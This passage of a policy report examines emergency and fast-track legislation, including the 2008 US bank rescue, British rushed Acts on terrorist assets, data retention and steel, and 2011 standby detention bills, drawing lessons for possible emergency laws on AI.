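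The House also changed the procedure as soon as it came into use. Under the Act, any member could have moved to take up the resolution. On January 15 the House adopted a rule that let only the majority leader, or someone he chose, make the motion, and gave him until January 22. Barney Frank, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the motion on the last day (Congressional Record, 2009).

The Congressional Research Service concludes that fast-track procedures bind the Senate more tightly than the House, because the Senate usually needs at least 60 votes to change them if any senator objects.

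### Bank shares instead of bad mortgages

Treasury planned to buy mortgage securities through reverse auctions, in which banks compete to sell at the lowest price. Paulson disliked the idea of the government owning banks. But markets kept falling after Bush signed the Act, with the Dow Jones Industrial Average losing 18% in a week, and banks became more reluctant to lend to each other. Paulson decided that buying stakes in banks would do more good than buying mortgage securities, because each dollar of new capital can support several dollars of lending.

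Officials worked out the terms in four days, from October 9 to October 13. On the last day, Paulson and Bernanke met the chief executives of the nine largest American banks and presented the plan, which all nine accepted.

Each bank could sell preferred stock to the Treasury, a kind of share that pays a fixed dividend but usually carries no vote. The dividend was 5% a year for five years, then rose to 9% to encourage banks to repay. The Treasury made the terms generous so that healthy banks would join as well as weak ones. Critics later complained that the Treasury had overpaid, and Swagel agrees that Warren Buffett got a better deal when he invested in Goldman Sachs.

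Two days later, the law firm Davis Polk described the program in *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2008) as a use of the "extraordinary discretion" Congress had just granted. Treasury set aside $250 billion for it, as much as the first installment. On November 12 Paulson announced that he would not buy mortgage assets through TARP. The first auction could not have taken place before December, and at the expected pace, spending the money might have taken more than two years.

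#### Would Congress have agreed?

Swagel denies that this was a trick. He writes that Paulson sincerely meant to buy mortgage assets, and that even the first three-page text would have allowed Treasury to buy shares in companies that issue mortgages. The final Act was broader still. It let Treasury buy financial instruments, which plainly include bank stock, and required only that the Secretary consult the Federal Reserve chairman and send his reasons to the relevant committees in writing.

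But Swagel also believes that Congress would never have passed a bill to buy stakes in banks. He expected no House Republican to support what opponents would have called nationalization, and thought Democrats would not have voted for it without Republican support. If he is right, Treasury used the law to do something Congress would have refused to authorize when it voted.

Members of Congress might have changed their minds by mid-October, when, as Swagel puts it, everyone understood that the crisis was real, but nobody asked them. The installments gave them no chance to object either, because whether they voted depended on how much Treasury wanted to spend, not on what it wanted to buy. Congress could also have made a change of purpose trigger a vote. That would have protected its decision better, but it would have sent Paulson back to the House in the worst week of the panic, two weeks after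 the House had rejected a rescue.

A separate bill for each new purpose would have let Congress set new conditions. For example, a December 2008 draft bill to aid carmakers, excerpted in the blog emptywheel's *The Draft Plan* (2008), would have required companies that took the money to drop their lawsuits against state limits on greenhouse gas emissions. Members had no similar chance to set conditions on Treasury's purchase of bank shares once they knew it was planned.

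### What the rescue achieved

By late January 2009, Treasury had put $194.2 billion into 317 institutions. The number eventually came to nearly 700, according to Brookings (2018).

A common measure of stress in the banking system is the gap between the interest rate banks charge each other for one-month loans and expected overnight rates. This gap had reached nearly 3.5 percentage points just before the October 13 meeting. It fell to about one point afterward, still twice its level before Lehman failed.

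It's hard to know how much of that improvement came from TARP. On the same Monday, the agency that insures bank deposits announced that it would guarantee new bank debt, and the Federal Reserve was also lending vast sums. Swagel cites research by the economists Pietro Veronesi and Luigi Zingales, who found that most of the benefit to financial markets came from the debt guarantee, which was not part of the $700 billion fund.

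The Congressional Oversight Panel (2009) was dissatisfied with the program. In April 2009, six months after the Act passed, it returned to a question from its first report: "What is Treasury's strategy?" Its members disagreed about whether to propose alternatives. President Obama had told Congress in February that he was "infuriated by the mismanagement" of the aid to banks, but he kept the office that ran the program largely intact.

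The panel's question shows that review continued after the vote, which is more than Congress did with the surveillance program of the 2000s. But the review came late. Treasury had already settled the terms for the nine largest banks ten days after the Act became law, before the president had nominated an inspector general and the Senate had voted to confirm one.

### Did Congress improve the plan or delay it?

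The senator who described the deposit insurance on October 1 called the bill "vastly improved" over Paulson's version because of its oversight, limits on executive pay and help for homeowners. Swagel thinks the core of the plan stayed the same and that some of the changes made it worse.

Swagel's best example is the rule against "unjust enrichment". Members of Congress didn't want speculators to buy mortgage securities cheaply and resell them to Treasury at a profit, so the Act required the Secretary to prevent any firm from selling an asset to Treasury for more than it had paid. This gave hedge funds less reason to buy securities from struggling banks before TARP was ready, though such purchases would have helped the banks immediately. Swagel says he and his colleagues explained this to Congress without success.

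Swagel also objected to the warrants, which Congress had added to the auction plan as a safeguard. If an auction would set the price of a mortgage security at $10, a seller that must also hand over warrants worth $2 will ask for $12, and the government gains nothing. Warrants in different banks are also worth different amounts, which makes the bids hard to compare. These were good objections to using warrants in auctions, but the auctions never took place. Treasury bought stakes in banks instead, and the warrants gave taxpayers a share of the gains if the banks recovered. Swagel accepts that warrants made sense for those purchases.

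The House's defeat of the bill delayed the signing by at most four days. According to the Rules Committee's report, the rejected bill already included the installments, the oversight board and the inspector general (U.S. House of Representatives, 2008). These were the most important safeguards, and members and their staff had negotiated them in the week after Treasury sent its request. The second version added the deposit insurance and the tax measures.

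The four-day delay probably didn't hold up the money much either. The auctions were not ready until late October, and officials did not start finalizing the terms for the bank shares until October 9. If the defeat did harm, it was by frightening investors, and the 9% fall in shares is evidence that it frightened them. But shares also fell steeply in the week after the Act passed, so a quick yes vote might not have calmed the markets for long.

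Swagel raises a different objection to asking Congress at all. Paulson and Bernanke could get their vote only by telling the public that the financial system was close to collapse. He thinks their warnings must have contributed to the sudden drop in household and business spending that fall, though he concedes that it would probably have happened anyway. Officials who asked Congress to shut down an AI model might face a similar problem, because the evidence that would persuade members could also show others how to misuse the model.

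## British emergency Acts passed within a week

In February 2008, the British Parliament took three days to pass a law nationalizing Northern Rock, a failing mortgage bank. Ministers gave the House of Commons about seven and a half hours to consider the 24-page bill. They had a majority there, so they ran little risk of the kind of defeat that the US Treasury's $700 billion rescue plan suffered in Congress that September.

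This was one of three rushed bills in less than 18 months, which together prompted an inquiry by the House of Lords Constitution Committee, whose members check bills for constitutional problems. The committee's report, *Fast-track Legislation* (2009), set out tests for later emergency bills. Parliament has since rushed through Acts on terrorists' assets, phone records and a steelworks. The first two each had an expiry date, as the committee wanted, but the steel Act did not.

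### What governments fast-track

The House of Lords Constitution Committee lists 49 fast-tracked bills in an appendix, grouped by the reason ministers gave for the hurry. All but one date from 1974 or later, and the Commons passed most of them in a single day.

| Reason | Bills |
|---|---|
| Northern Ireland's peace process and devolution | 9 |
| Errors or doubts in existing law | 7 |
| Public bodies' borrowing limits and other funding | 7 |
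| Court judgments | 6 |
| Economic crises | 4 |
| Terrorism | 4 |
| International agreements | 4 |
| Other reasons, including a prison dispute and dangerous dogs | 8 |

Only eight of the bills dealt with terrorism or economic crises. Many of the others addressed problems that were hardly emergencies. A 1990 bill, for example, corrected a mistake that had made the owners of holiday caravans liable for a local tax.

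The committee heard conflicting evidence on whether fast-tracked laws are bad. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, called rushed laws "invariably bad", but its witness could name only one fast-tracked Act that had proved redundant or unworkable, the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991. Kenneth Baker, the minister behind that Act, said it had worked well until Parliament weakened it.

A rushed law can also go unused. After a bomb killed 29 people in Omagh in August 1998, Parliament returned early and took two days to pass a law letting courts treat a senior police officer's opinion as evidence that someone belonged to a banned group. In 2009 the chief prosecutor for England and Wales could find no prosecution that had used it.

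The same Act made it a crime to conspire in Britain to commit offenses abroad, a measure Prime Minister Tony Blair described at the time as a long-held plan. Sir John Chilcot, a retired senior official, told the committee that officials find it "nearly irresistible" to add such items to a fast bill. Ministers can also find new uses for a rushed law. In 2008 they used an anti-terrorism Act from 2001 to freeze the assets of Landsbanki, a collapsing Icelandic bank.

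Governments have sometimes prepared in advance to pass laws quickly. Chilcot recalled that in 1969 the Home Secretary, James Callaghan, commissioned draft bills in case the crisis in Northern Ireland grew worse. The government's chief drafter also wrote a handbook on how to pass a bill quickly, and officials needed both the drafts and the handbook four years later.

According to the law professor Clive Walker, the Home Office also had secret plans ready before it rushed through an anti-terrorism Act in 1974. He didn't object to the planning, but he thought ministers should show Parliament such drafts well before a crisis, as they did with draft detention bills in 2011.

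### Eight questions for ministers

The committee recommended that a minister who wants to fast-track a bill should make a statement to the Lords answering eight questions, which in substance are:

- Why is the hurry necessary?
- What justifies it for each part of the bill?
- What have ministers done to give Parliament as much time as possible?
- How much influence have outside groups had on the policy?
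- Does the bill have a sunset clause, and if not, why not?
- Does it provide for a later review, and if not, why not?
- Have ministers checked whether existing law would be enough?
- Have the relevant committees had a chance to examine the bill?

Ministers had argued for deciding on sunset clauses case by case. The committee thought this gave too little protection and wanted every fast-tracked bill to have a sunset clause unless ministers could justify leaving it out. It also wanted each Act to be reviewed, ideally within a year and within two at the latest.

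Some witnesses doubted that expiry dates would help much. Parliament had to renew the 1974 Act regularly, and did so year after year. Brice Dickson, a law professor in Belfast, said the debates were short and members had little evidence of how the Act was working. Many of its "temporary" provisions became part of a permanent Act in 2000. The US Congress also kept renewing the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act until 2020.

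The committee could not force ministers to give good answers. Its only threat was to advise peers to vote against suspending the rule that bars the Lords from taking two stages of a bill on one day. If peers did, the bill could still pass, but it would take longer.

### Northern Ireland and the habit of haste

Between 1995 and 2009, ministers from the Northern Ireland Office fast-tracked 13 bills. John McEldowney, another law professor, told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that 40% of legislation on Northern Ireland had been fast-tracked.

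Ministers often had a good reason for fast-tracking a bill, because a peace deal could fall apart if Parliament took months to put it into law. But Chilcot, who had run the Northern Ireland Office, thought fast-tracking had become too easy. Parties in the talks had learned that Parliament would change the law for them within days. Sir Joseph Pilling, another former head of the department, agreed that a deadline puts less pressure on negotiators once they know Parliament will hurry.

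Sir Jonathan Phillips, who ran the department in 2009, denied that standards had slipped. He pointed out that the most important laws, including the one that set up the devolved government in 1998, had gone through at normal speed.

While the inquiry was under way, ministers fast-tracked another bill, to prepare for moving control of policing and justice to Belfast. They introduced it on February 23, 2009, and it became law on March 12. Northern Ireland's First Minister, Peter Robinson, objected to how the Commons handled it. The committee accepted that earlier bills had needed to move fast but said fast-tracking should not be "the norm". The Leader of the House of Lords hoped this bill would be the last to be fast-tracked.

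In 2019 the House of Lords Constitution Committee criticized another such bill, and its 2025 collection of standards calls the practice "constitutionally unacceptable" unless the case is exceptional and urgent.

A fast-track procedure for AI laws could create the same habit, because ministers who know they can get a law within days have less reason to write permanent rules at a normal pace.

### Why a Commons majority makes the vote a weak check

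A British government holds office because it can command a majority in the Commons, and that same majority can decide how many hours the House spends on a bill. The Commons has no equivalent of the US Senate's 60-vote threshold, so ministers can pass almost any bill through it in a day if their own party stays loyal.

That loyalty also makes the vote a poor test of whether a bill is necessary. Eric Metcalfe of the human rights group JUSTICE told the committee he knew of no case in the previous 20 or 30 years in which Parliament had refused a government's request to fast-track a bill. Chris Bryant, then deputy leader of the Commons, insisted that Parliament makes the final decision but acknowledged that other parties have no veto there. Opponents can expose a weak case in debate, and government members can rebel, but they have to do so within hours, usually before they have had time to study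 the bill.

The House of Lords is a stronger check, because the government has no guaranteed majority there. The committee found six bills that went through the Commons in a day but then spent the normal time in the Lords. The constitutional lawyer Anthony Bradley thought this cast doubt on whether they were urgent. But a bill can be urgent even if the Lords takes the normal time over it. Ministers rushed the dangerous dogs bill through the Commons in June, for example, which left the Lords enough time to consider it normally before the summer break.

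In a real emergency, peers have a lot of leverage because a few days' delay can defeat a bill's purpose. But they are unelected and may not want the blame if something goes wrong while they debate.

Fast procedures can also make amendment impossible in practice. To impose direct rule on Northern Ireland in 1972, ministers introduced nearly identical bills in both Houses at once. If the Commons had amended its copy, the Lords would have had to debate the text again, and the minister, William Whitelaw, would not have had his powers by Easter. Pilling, then a young official, had to write notes explaining why each amendment was terrible, but he couldn't say that the real reason was a lack of time to accept any.

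### Temporary Acts

A stopgap Act partly avoids this problem, because Parliament can settle the permanent rules later. Two of the three Acts below had expiry dates to force that decision.

| | Asset freezing, 2010 | Data retention, 2014 | Steel, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted the bill | Court ruling, January 27 | Court ruling, April 8 | Plan to close furnaces, March 27 |
| Introduced | February 5 | July 14 | April 12 |
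| Became law | February 10 | July 17 | April 12 |
| Expiry date | December 31, 2010 | December 31, 2016 | None |
| Replacement became law | December 16, 2010 | November 29, 2016 | July 15, 2026 |

#### Terrorists' assets, 2010

The United Nations Act 1946 lets ministers make orders to carry out UN Security Council decisions. Ministers must show these orders to Parliament but do not need a vote. After 2001 the Treasury used this pre-delegated power to freeze the assets of people it reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism. These people needed the Treasury's permission even to receive money for ordinary living costs.

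On January 27, 2010, in *HM Treasury v Ahmed*, the Supreme Court held that the 1946 Act did not authorize such an order. The Security Council had told countries to freeze terrorists' assets, but the Treasury's order also covered people who were only suspects. The judges held that Parliament had to clearly authorize such a severe override of basic rights, and that general words in an old statute were not enough.

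The Treasury asked the court to suspend its ruling while ministers prepared a law. The judges refused on February 4, partly because a suspension might have misled banks into thinking the orders were still valid. Ministers introduced a bill the next day, a Friday. The Commons passed it on Monday, and it became law on Wednesday.

The Terrorist Asset-Freezing (Temporary Provisions) Act 2010 only kept existing rules in force, by declaring that the Treasury's orders would count as valid until the end of that year. Members could therefore understand the bill in an afternoon.

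After an election in May, a new government introduced a permanent bill at normal speed. The resulting Act let the Treasury freeze a person's assets on reasonable suspicion for only 30 days, after which it needed reasonable grounds to believe that the person was involved in terrorism. People could also appeal to a court against the decision itself. These were improvements, but for most of 2010 the suspects remained subject to the rules the Supreme Court had just rejected.

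The case also shows a risk of relying on an old, broad power. The Treasury had avoided a vote for years and then suddenly lost its authority. The US Commerce Department took a similar risk when it relied on export law in June 2026.

#### Phone records, 2014

British regulations required phone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications for a year. The records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they had said. The regulations were based on an EU directive, which the EU's Court of Justice struck down on April 8, 2014, because it interfered too much with privacy. The ruling left the regulations without a legal basis, and ministers feared that companies would start deleting the records.

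Ministers did not announce a bill until July 10, by which time the leaders of the three largest parties had agreed to it. Ministers introduced it the following Monday, after 97 days of preparation. The Commons took all the remaining stages on Tuesday and passed it by 449 votes to 33. The Lords finished on Thursday, so Parliament had four days to consider the bill.

In 2009 the law professor David Miers told the Constitution Committee that governments should not use fast-tracking for problems they could have predicted. The government clearly did so with the data retention bill. Officials needed time to study the judgment, but ministers could have published a draft in May or June and let outsiders comment while the parties negotiated. The agreement between party leaders also left most members with little influence over the text.

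The Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act restored the old duty and also stated that British interception warrants could apply to companies abroad, which ministers described as a clarification of existing law. The other parties got a sunset clause and an independent review of surveillance powers in return for their support. David Anderson, the lawyer who led the review, reported in June 2015, early enough to influence the Act's replacement.

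Two members of Parliament, the Conservative David Davis and Labour's Tom Watson, challenged the Act in court. In July 2015 the High Court ruled that its main section broke EU law because it did not limit access to the records to cases of serious crime, and because officials could get the records without approval from a court or another independent body. The judges remarked that laws made in haste are more prone to error. They gave Parliament until March 2016 to fix the problem, but ministers appealed and the Act stayed in use.

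The EU's Court of Justice ruled against general data retention on December 21, 2016. The Act expired ten days later under its sunset clause, more than a year before Britain's Court of Appeal gave its final judgment in January 2018.

Parliament spent much longer on the replacement. Ministers published a draft in November 2015, and three committees examined it before the bill was introduced in March 2016. Yet in April 2018 the High Court found the same two faults in the new retention rules. Members had known about both faults for well over a year when they passed the new law, so lack of time cannot explain why the faults remained.

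#### A steelworks, 2025

On March 27, 2025, British Steel announced plans to close the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, as the Labour MP Vaz (2025) recounts in *Parliament recalled Saturday 12 April 2025 to pass The Steel Industry*. Talks between the government and the company's Chinese owner, Jingye, then failed. A blast furnace is very hard to restart once it has gone cold, so ministers wanted to keep the furnaces supplied with raw materials. They recalled Parliament, which passed the law they wanted in one day.

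The *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* applies when a steel company in England has stopped using its equipment or might stop, and the Business Secretary considers it in the public interest to keep the equipment running. He can then direct the company to sign contracts, make payments or appoint new managers. Anyone who disobeys without a reasonable excuse can go to prison for up to two years. If he thinks the company might disobey, he can take control himself. Officials can then do anything with the equipment that the company could do, and can use force to enter the site.

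Members had returned to save one steelworks, but the Act they passed doesn't mention British Steel. It applies to every steel company with plant in England, has no expiry date and requires no vote or report to Parliament when a minister uses it. An emergency Act on AI could likewise create a standing power over a whole industry if it applied to every developer instead of the one whose model had caused the emergency.

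##### What the Lords asked for

Parallel Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill Debate* (2025) shows that peers found some of the bill's weaknesses within hours. Baroness Freeman noticed that one clause could mean the minister had to be at the steelworks in person. The government's spokeswoman, Baroness Jones, confirmed that officials could act on his behalf. Other peers asked how much force officials could use. Jones said the force had to be lawful, but Lord Hunt, for the Conservatives, did not think she had fully answered.

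Hunt also proposed a one-year sunset clause. Jones replied that the future was too uncertain for a deadline, that workers needed security, and that ministers might otherwise have to repeat the whole process. The last reason is weak, since a sunset clause is meant to make ministers repeat the process, and they had just shown that it could take a single Saturday. Hunt's amendment may not have achieved much, though, because as worded it would have stopped ministers from intervening at another company after a year but might not have ended directions already given to British Steel.

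Jones offered updates every four sitting weeks and a full debate in the Lords within six months. Hunt accepted the offer and withdrew his amendment. According to Ghazi's *Anything but Ironclad*, other peers had proposed that the law itself require regular reports or debates, but none of those proposals went to a vote. The Lords passed the bill unchanged.

By 2025, the notes that accompany a fast-tracked bill had to answer questions the Constitution Committee had designed to make ministers justify themselves. Baroness Laing, a member of the committee, pointed out that the notes to the steel bill stated that it had no sunset clause and no arrangements for later review, but gave no reasons for either omission (Parallel Parliament).

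The House of Lords Constitution Committee published *Fast-track legislation and the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* (2025) on May 8. The report criticized the government for leaving the promised updates and debate out of the bill without a clear reason, as Ghazi recounts. Two days earlier, the committee had published its collected standards, which include the principle that Parliament should not fast-track changes intended to be permanent. Jones replied in July, but the promises were still not written into law.

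##### How ministers used the power

Ministers gave British Steel directions, sent officials to Scunthorpe to work alongside its managers, and updated Parliament regularly. In May they reported in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2025) that they were working on an impact assessment, which departments normally prepare before a bill reaches Parliament. They were still working on it in July (UK Parliament).

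The Lords held the promised debate on October 23, 11 days late. By then the government had provided about £270 million, mostly for raw materials, wages and small suppliers' bills, according to Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* (2025). Hunt regretted that the Commons was not holding its own debate. He reminded ministers that the Business Secretary had said in April, "I do not want these powers a minute longer than is necessary", and asked when they would no longer be needed. Ministers said they would decide whether to keep the Act once they and Jingye had agreed on the company's future.

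By February 2026 the cost had reached about £370 million and the directions were still in force (UK Parliament). The updates to members included the cost of using the power, but never required them to decide whether ministers should keep it.

In May 2026 the new Business Secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to a Commons committee that he would introduce a bill to allow nationalization and would repeal the 2025 Act (Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State* (2026)). The Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act became law on July 15, and the government took over British Steel the next day (Railway PRO's *British Steel enters public ownership to safeguard UK steel industry* (2026)).

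This time ministers included a sunset clause. Their powers to take over steel companies expire two years after the Act became law unless ministers extend them. The Commons voted 266 to 81 against an amendment to prevent an extension (Vaz, *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*). The Lords then secured a smaller change, which limits each extension to two years (Westminster Brief).

Peers were apparently less successful with clause 50, which gave ministers a broad power to modify other laws in connection with a takeover. The Constitution Committee recommended removing it, and Hunt and a colleague proposed an amendment to do so (UK Parliament). Ministers seem to have kept a power of this kind, because one of the first two sets of regulations under the Act is titled "Modification of the Law" (UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026 Work packageable things*).

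## Britain's 2011 choice between emergency bills and a ministerial power

In January 2011 British ministers gave up a power to hold terrorist suspects for up to 28 days without charge. They planned to keep a bill ready so that Parliament could restore the power in an emergency. A committee of both Houses studied the plan and instead recommended a standing power for the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for policing and counter-terrorism. Both sides wanted a normal limit of 14 days, with 28 possible in a crisis, but they disagreed about who should decide to extend it.

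### From 28 days to 14

British police had to charge or release a suspect within four days for any crime except terrorism. The limit for terrorism suspects was 28 days, under a temporary order that Parliament kept renewing, although the police rarely needed that long. Damian Green, a Home Office minister, told the Commons that the police had held 11 people for more than 14 days, none of them since July 2007 (Parallel Parliament, 2011). They had held six of the 11 for the full 28 days, then charged three and released three.

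Green announced that the order would lapse within days. He said ministers would prepare an emergency bill, but the limit could go back up only if Parliament passed it. Ed Balls, speaking for the opposition, asked what would happen if the police arrested a terrorist suspect the following Monday. The question was fair, because the Home Office did not publish the draft bill until February 11, 17 days after the limit had dropped to 14 days.

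### One change to the law, in two versions

The Home Office's *Draft Detention of Terrorist Suspects (temporary extension) Bills* (2011) were meant only to raise the detention limit temporarily to 28 days. One version amended the law as it stood, and the other amended the law as it would stand after the Protection of Freedoms Bill, which ministers were then taking through Parliament, made 14 days the permanent limit. A bill that amends a statute has to match its wording, so officials who keep one in reserve must revise it whenever the statute changes.

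Under either draft, the police would still have had to persuade a High Court judge to extend each suspect's detention. Ministers also confirmed that the police could use the extra time only to finish an investigation, not just to keep a dangerous person off the streets.

Theresa May, the Home Secretary, described three situations in which she might need the bill. James Brokenshire, one of her ministers, set them out in Parallel Parliament's *Protection of Freedoms Bill Debate* (2011):

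- The police and prosecutors expect to run several complex investigations at the same time.
- An investigation looks too complex to finish in 14 days, but the police have not yet arrested anyone.
- The police have already arrested suspects and are running out of time.

The last of these left Parliament very little time. Paul Goggins, a Labour member of the committee, pointed out that nine to eleven days might have passed before the police realized they needed longer. Parliament would then have only three or four days to pass the bill.

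Ministers cited a bill on police bail from that summer as proof that Parliament could move quickly. According to UK Parliament's *MPs debate Police (Detention and Bail) Bill* (2011), the Commons took it from second to third reading on July 7. It became law five days later. Even that would have been too slow for a suspect who had already spent eleven days in custody.

### The committee's inquiry

The joint committee had six members from each House. Its chairman, Lord Armstrong of Ilminster, had once worked at the Home Office for four years. The members began work in March 2011, met 11 times and held seven public sessions.

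They heard from May and from Keir Starmer, then the chief prosecutor for England and Wales. David Anderson, the independent reviewer of terrorism laws, and his predecessor, Lord Carlile, also gave evidence. Other witnesses included Jack Straw, a former Home Secretary, and the human rights group JUSTICE. Most witnesses accepted that the government needed some way to go beyond 14 days. Lord Macdonald, a former chief prosecutor, thought only a "national catastrophe" could justify doing so.

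#### The case for a vote

Ministers argued that a power that is always available stops being exceptional. Parliament had meant the 28-day limit for rare cases, but its renewal had become routine. May wrote that a standing power would make it less clear that 14 days was the normal maximum. Lord Henley, a Home Office minister, said that if the power existed, there would always be arguments for using it instead of asking Parliament (Hansard, 2012).

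Tom Brake, a Liberal Democrat, saw the difficulty of passing a bill as an advantage. He had heard that in some cases the police had not worked hard enough during the first 14 days, and he thought they would work harder if an extension required an Act of Parliament. Some members also doubted that government colleagues would restrain a Home Secretary. Under the committee's plan, the Home Secretary would need the agreement of the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, but David Winnick, a Labour member, thought it unrealistic to expect the Attorney General to refuse.

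The detention figures only partly support the ministers. Members had come to renew the 28-day limit out of habit, but the police held nobody beyond 14 days in its last three and a half years. A standing power can therefore stay exceptional in practice, at least when a judge has to approve each use.

#### When Parliament is away

Parliament might not be sitting when ministers needed the bill. Its clerks advised that recalling members from recess would take at least 48 hours, which could use up half the time left in an urgent case. The Hansard Society's *How is Parliament recalled?* (2024) gives the usual interval as 36 to 72 hours, though the rules set no minimum.

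Members often cited the Omagh bombing of 1998. Goggins, citing Straw, said that Parliament took nine days to return. Baroness Liddell, another committee member, remembered Straw describing a delay of three weeks, probably in the same case. The bomb exploded on August 15, and according to UK Parliament's list of recalls, members met 18 days later, on September 2. But ministers presumably spent part of that time deciding what law they wanted and drafting it, and a bill prepared in advance would have shortened the delay.

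Brokenshire replied that members had returned within days after the riots of August 2011. But they returned for statements and a debate, with no bill to pass. The Hansard Society lists only two recalls between 1947 and 2011, in 1950 and 1998, as involving legislation. In 2025, Parliament returned and passed the steel Act on the same day.

After Parliament has been dissolved for an election, nobody can recall it, because it no longer exists. A pre-drafted bill cannot become law until the new Parliament meets, which can be well over a month later.

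#### Voting on secrets

The committee's other main objection was that there were limits to what members could safely be told about a case. Starmer and Carlile warned that disclosing too much publicly could prejudice a later trial. May conceded in May 2011 that members would have to vote without knowing the details of the cases, according to the Daily Telegraph's *Extending terrorists detention to 28 days* (2011).

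Alun Michael, a Labour member of the committee, thought this left no good way to hold the debate. In the October debate, as recorded on Parallel Parliament, he said that members would have too little evidence to scrutinize the bill if ministers kept to generalities, but that discussing the actual cases could damage the trials. Goggins doubted that members could be relied on to stay silent, and asked colleagues to imagine speaking just after a bomb had killed 50 or 100 of their own constituents.

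Ministers answered that Parliament would decide whether a 28-day limit should be available, while a judge would decide whether to keep a particular suspect in custody. An earlier government had made a similar argument in 2008, when it wanted a 42-day limit. In a paper from that time, it predicted that debates could be "serious and detailed" without touching on individual suspects. The House of Lords rejected the 42-day plan.

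The distinction works reasonably well if ministers bring the bill before any arrests, but badly if one or two people are already in custody and everyone knows the bill is about them. Henley accepted that the danger to trials would arise mainly once suspects were in custody, and said officials had worked with the police and prosecutors so that they could decide early.

Baroness Royall, who led the Labour peers, also warned that a future jury might conclude from the mere use of the emergency power that the case was unusually grave. The same objection applies to a ministerial order, because the committee wanted the Home Secretary to announce any order to both Houses.

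An AI emergency might not involve a jury, but if the evidence were classified, legislators could face the same choice between a vague debate and one that discloses harmful details.

### What the committee recommended

On June 23, 2011, the committee reported that the draft bills were "unsatisfactory and unreliable" (UK Parliament, *Committee publishes report on pre-charge detention*, 2011). It recommended that the Home Secretary should be able to raise the limit on pre-charge detention to 28 days by order, with the Attorney General's agreement. The order would expire after three months, and there would be an independent review of the case for making it.

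Members also considered giving the decision to the chief prosecutor. This would have been simpler, but they thought someone directly accountable to Parliament should make such a serious decision if Parliament could not.

Goggins turned the plan into an amendment with an unusually strong safeguard. The Home Secretary would have to report every year on any orders she had made. Unless both Houses approved the report within six weeks, the power would end, along with any order in force. Congress gave itself much less protection in the 2008 bank rescue, when the Treasury got the second half of its money unless Congress acted to stop it. However, the British vote might come months after the police had released or charged everyone affected.

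Armstrong worried more that a Home Secretary wouldn't dare to ask for the power than that she would use it too often. If explaining the bill to Parliament looked too difficult, he said, she might let a suspect go and accept the risk of an attack. Ministers could reply that making extensions hard to obtain will inevitably prevent some justified ones. How hard it should be depends on how often 14 days will be too short, and the record since 2007 suggested that this would be very rare.

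### A power for elections only

May replied in October. She kept the draft bills as the main plan, but accepted that they could not work without a Parliament. Her solution became section 58 of the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. The three schemes divide the decision differently:

| | Draft bills | Committee's plan | 2012 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raises the limit | Parliament | Home Secretary, with the Attorney General's agreement | Home Secretary |
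| When | Whenever Parliament can meet | At any time | From the dissolution of Parliament until the new one's first Queen's (now King's) Speech |
| Vote in Parliament | Before the limit rises | On an annual report | Within 20 days, not counting time when Parliament is dissolved or away |

Ministers also adopted two of the committee's safeguards, which Brokenshire promised to add to the draft bills. The chief prosecutor would normally have to consent in person before the police asked a judge for more than 14 days' detention, and an independent reviewer would have to examine every such case. The inquiry therefore improved the plan, even though its members had rejected it.

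An order lasts three months and can cover people already in custody. If it lapses, the police must immediately release anyone held only because of it. The power is therefore interim, but the wait for a vote can be long. According to the official notes to the *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012* (2012), the 20 days allowed for approval exclude any period when Parliament is dissolved. In 2024 Parliament was dissolved on May 30 and the new one met on July 9, so an order made on the first day of the dissolution could have lasted about two months without approval. The police could have held a suspect for 28 days and released him before Parliament voted.

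The concession drew criticism from both directions. The civil liberties group Liberty said the Home Secretary could use the new power whenever it was "operationally convenient". A peer who had sat on the committee called that "absolutely untrue" in a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, and the text supports him, because the power exists only around an election and only in urgent cases. Others thought ministers had undermined their own principle. William Cash, a Conservative, asked why 28 days should be acceptable during an election and not at other times. However, Parliament cannot vote during an election, but it can usually return from a recess within two or three days.

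Armstrong tried twice to extend the power to times when Parliament was sitting or in recess. In February 2012 he proposed letting the Home Secretary act by order if a bill would take too long, endanger a trial or create an unacceptable security risk. Royall supported him, so the opposition was offering ministers more power than they wanted. Henley refused, and Armstrong withdrew the amendment "with apprehension".

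### Bills that nobody has introduced

Ministers have never introduced either of the draft detention bills, and the limit is still 14 days. No Home Secretary has made an order under the 2012 Act either, although the conditions for one arose in 2017. Parliament had already been dissolved for an election when a bomber killed 22 people in Manchester on May 22, and it had not yet returned when attackers killed eight more around London Bridge on June 3. The police had to work within the 14-day limit in both investigations.

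The need for a vote may have discouraged ministers, as Armstrong feared. But the simplest explanation is that the police managed without the extra time, as they had since 2007. So the episode doesn't show how fast Parliament would have passed the bill.

The British case does show that a bill written in advance can get careful scrutiny that a crisis would leave no time for. The committee had more than three months to examine a change that Parliament might later have to pass in three days, and it identified the gap during elections before anyone was relying on the bill. The US Treasury's private list of options for rescuing banks, written in 2008, was not publicly examined in this way.

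The detention bills were also unusually easy to prepare, because officials knew which statute to change and by how much. A second draft bill, which the Home Office published in September 2011, was harder to judge. It would have allowed tougher restrictions on terrorist suspects who could not be prosecuted. Officials wrote in the Home Office's *Report on Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Bill* that they hoped never to need it. Another joint committee complained of a "lack of clarity" about the bill's purpose, according to UK Parliament's *Report on the Draft Enhanced Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Bill* (2012). In 2015 Parliament put one of the tougher measures, forcing suspects to move to another area, into permanent law. Drafts kept for an emergency can thus supply ideas for ordinary legislation.

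### American standby bills for a nuclear war

During the Cold War, American officials kept papers ready for the president to use after a nuclear attack, when Congress might barely be able to meet. These papers, now known as presidential emergency action documents, included orders and proclamations that the president could sign on his own, as well as proposed legislation. One of the bills, the Defense Resources Act, would have given him sweeping control over the economy. No attack came, so Congress never had to vote on it.

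The government also built Congress a secret bunker under the Greenbrier hotel in West Virginia, with a meeting room for each chamber. It was ready by the early 1960s, and The Washington Post revealed it in 1992. Members would have had to travel some 250 miles from Washington before they could pass anything there.

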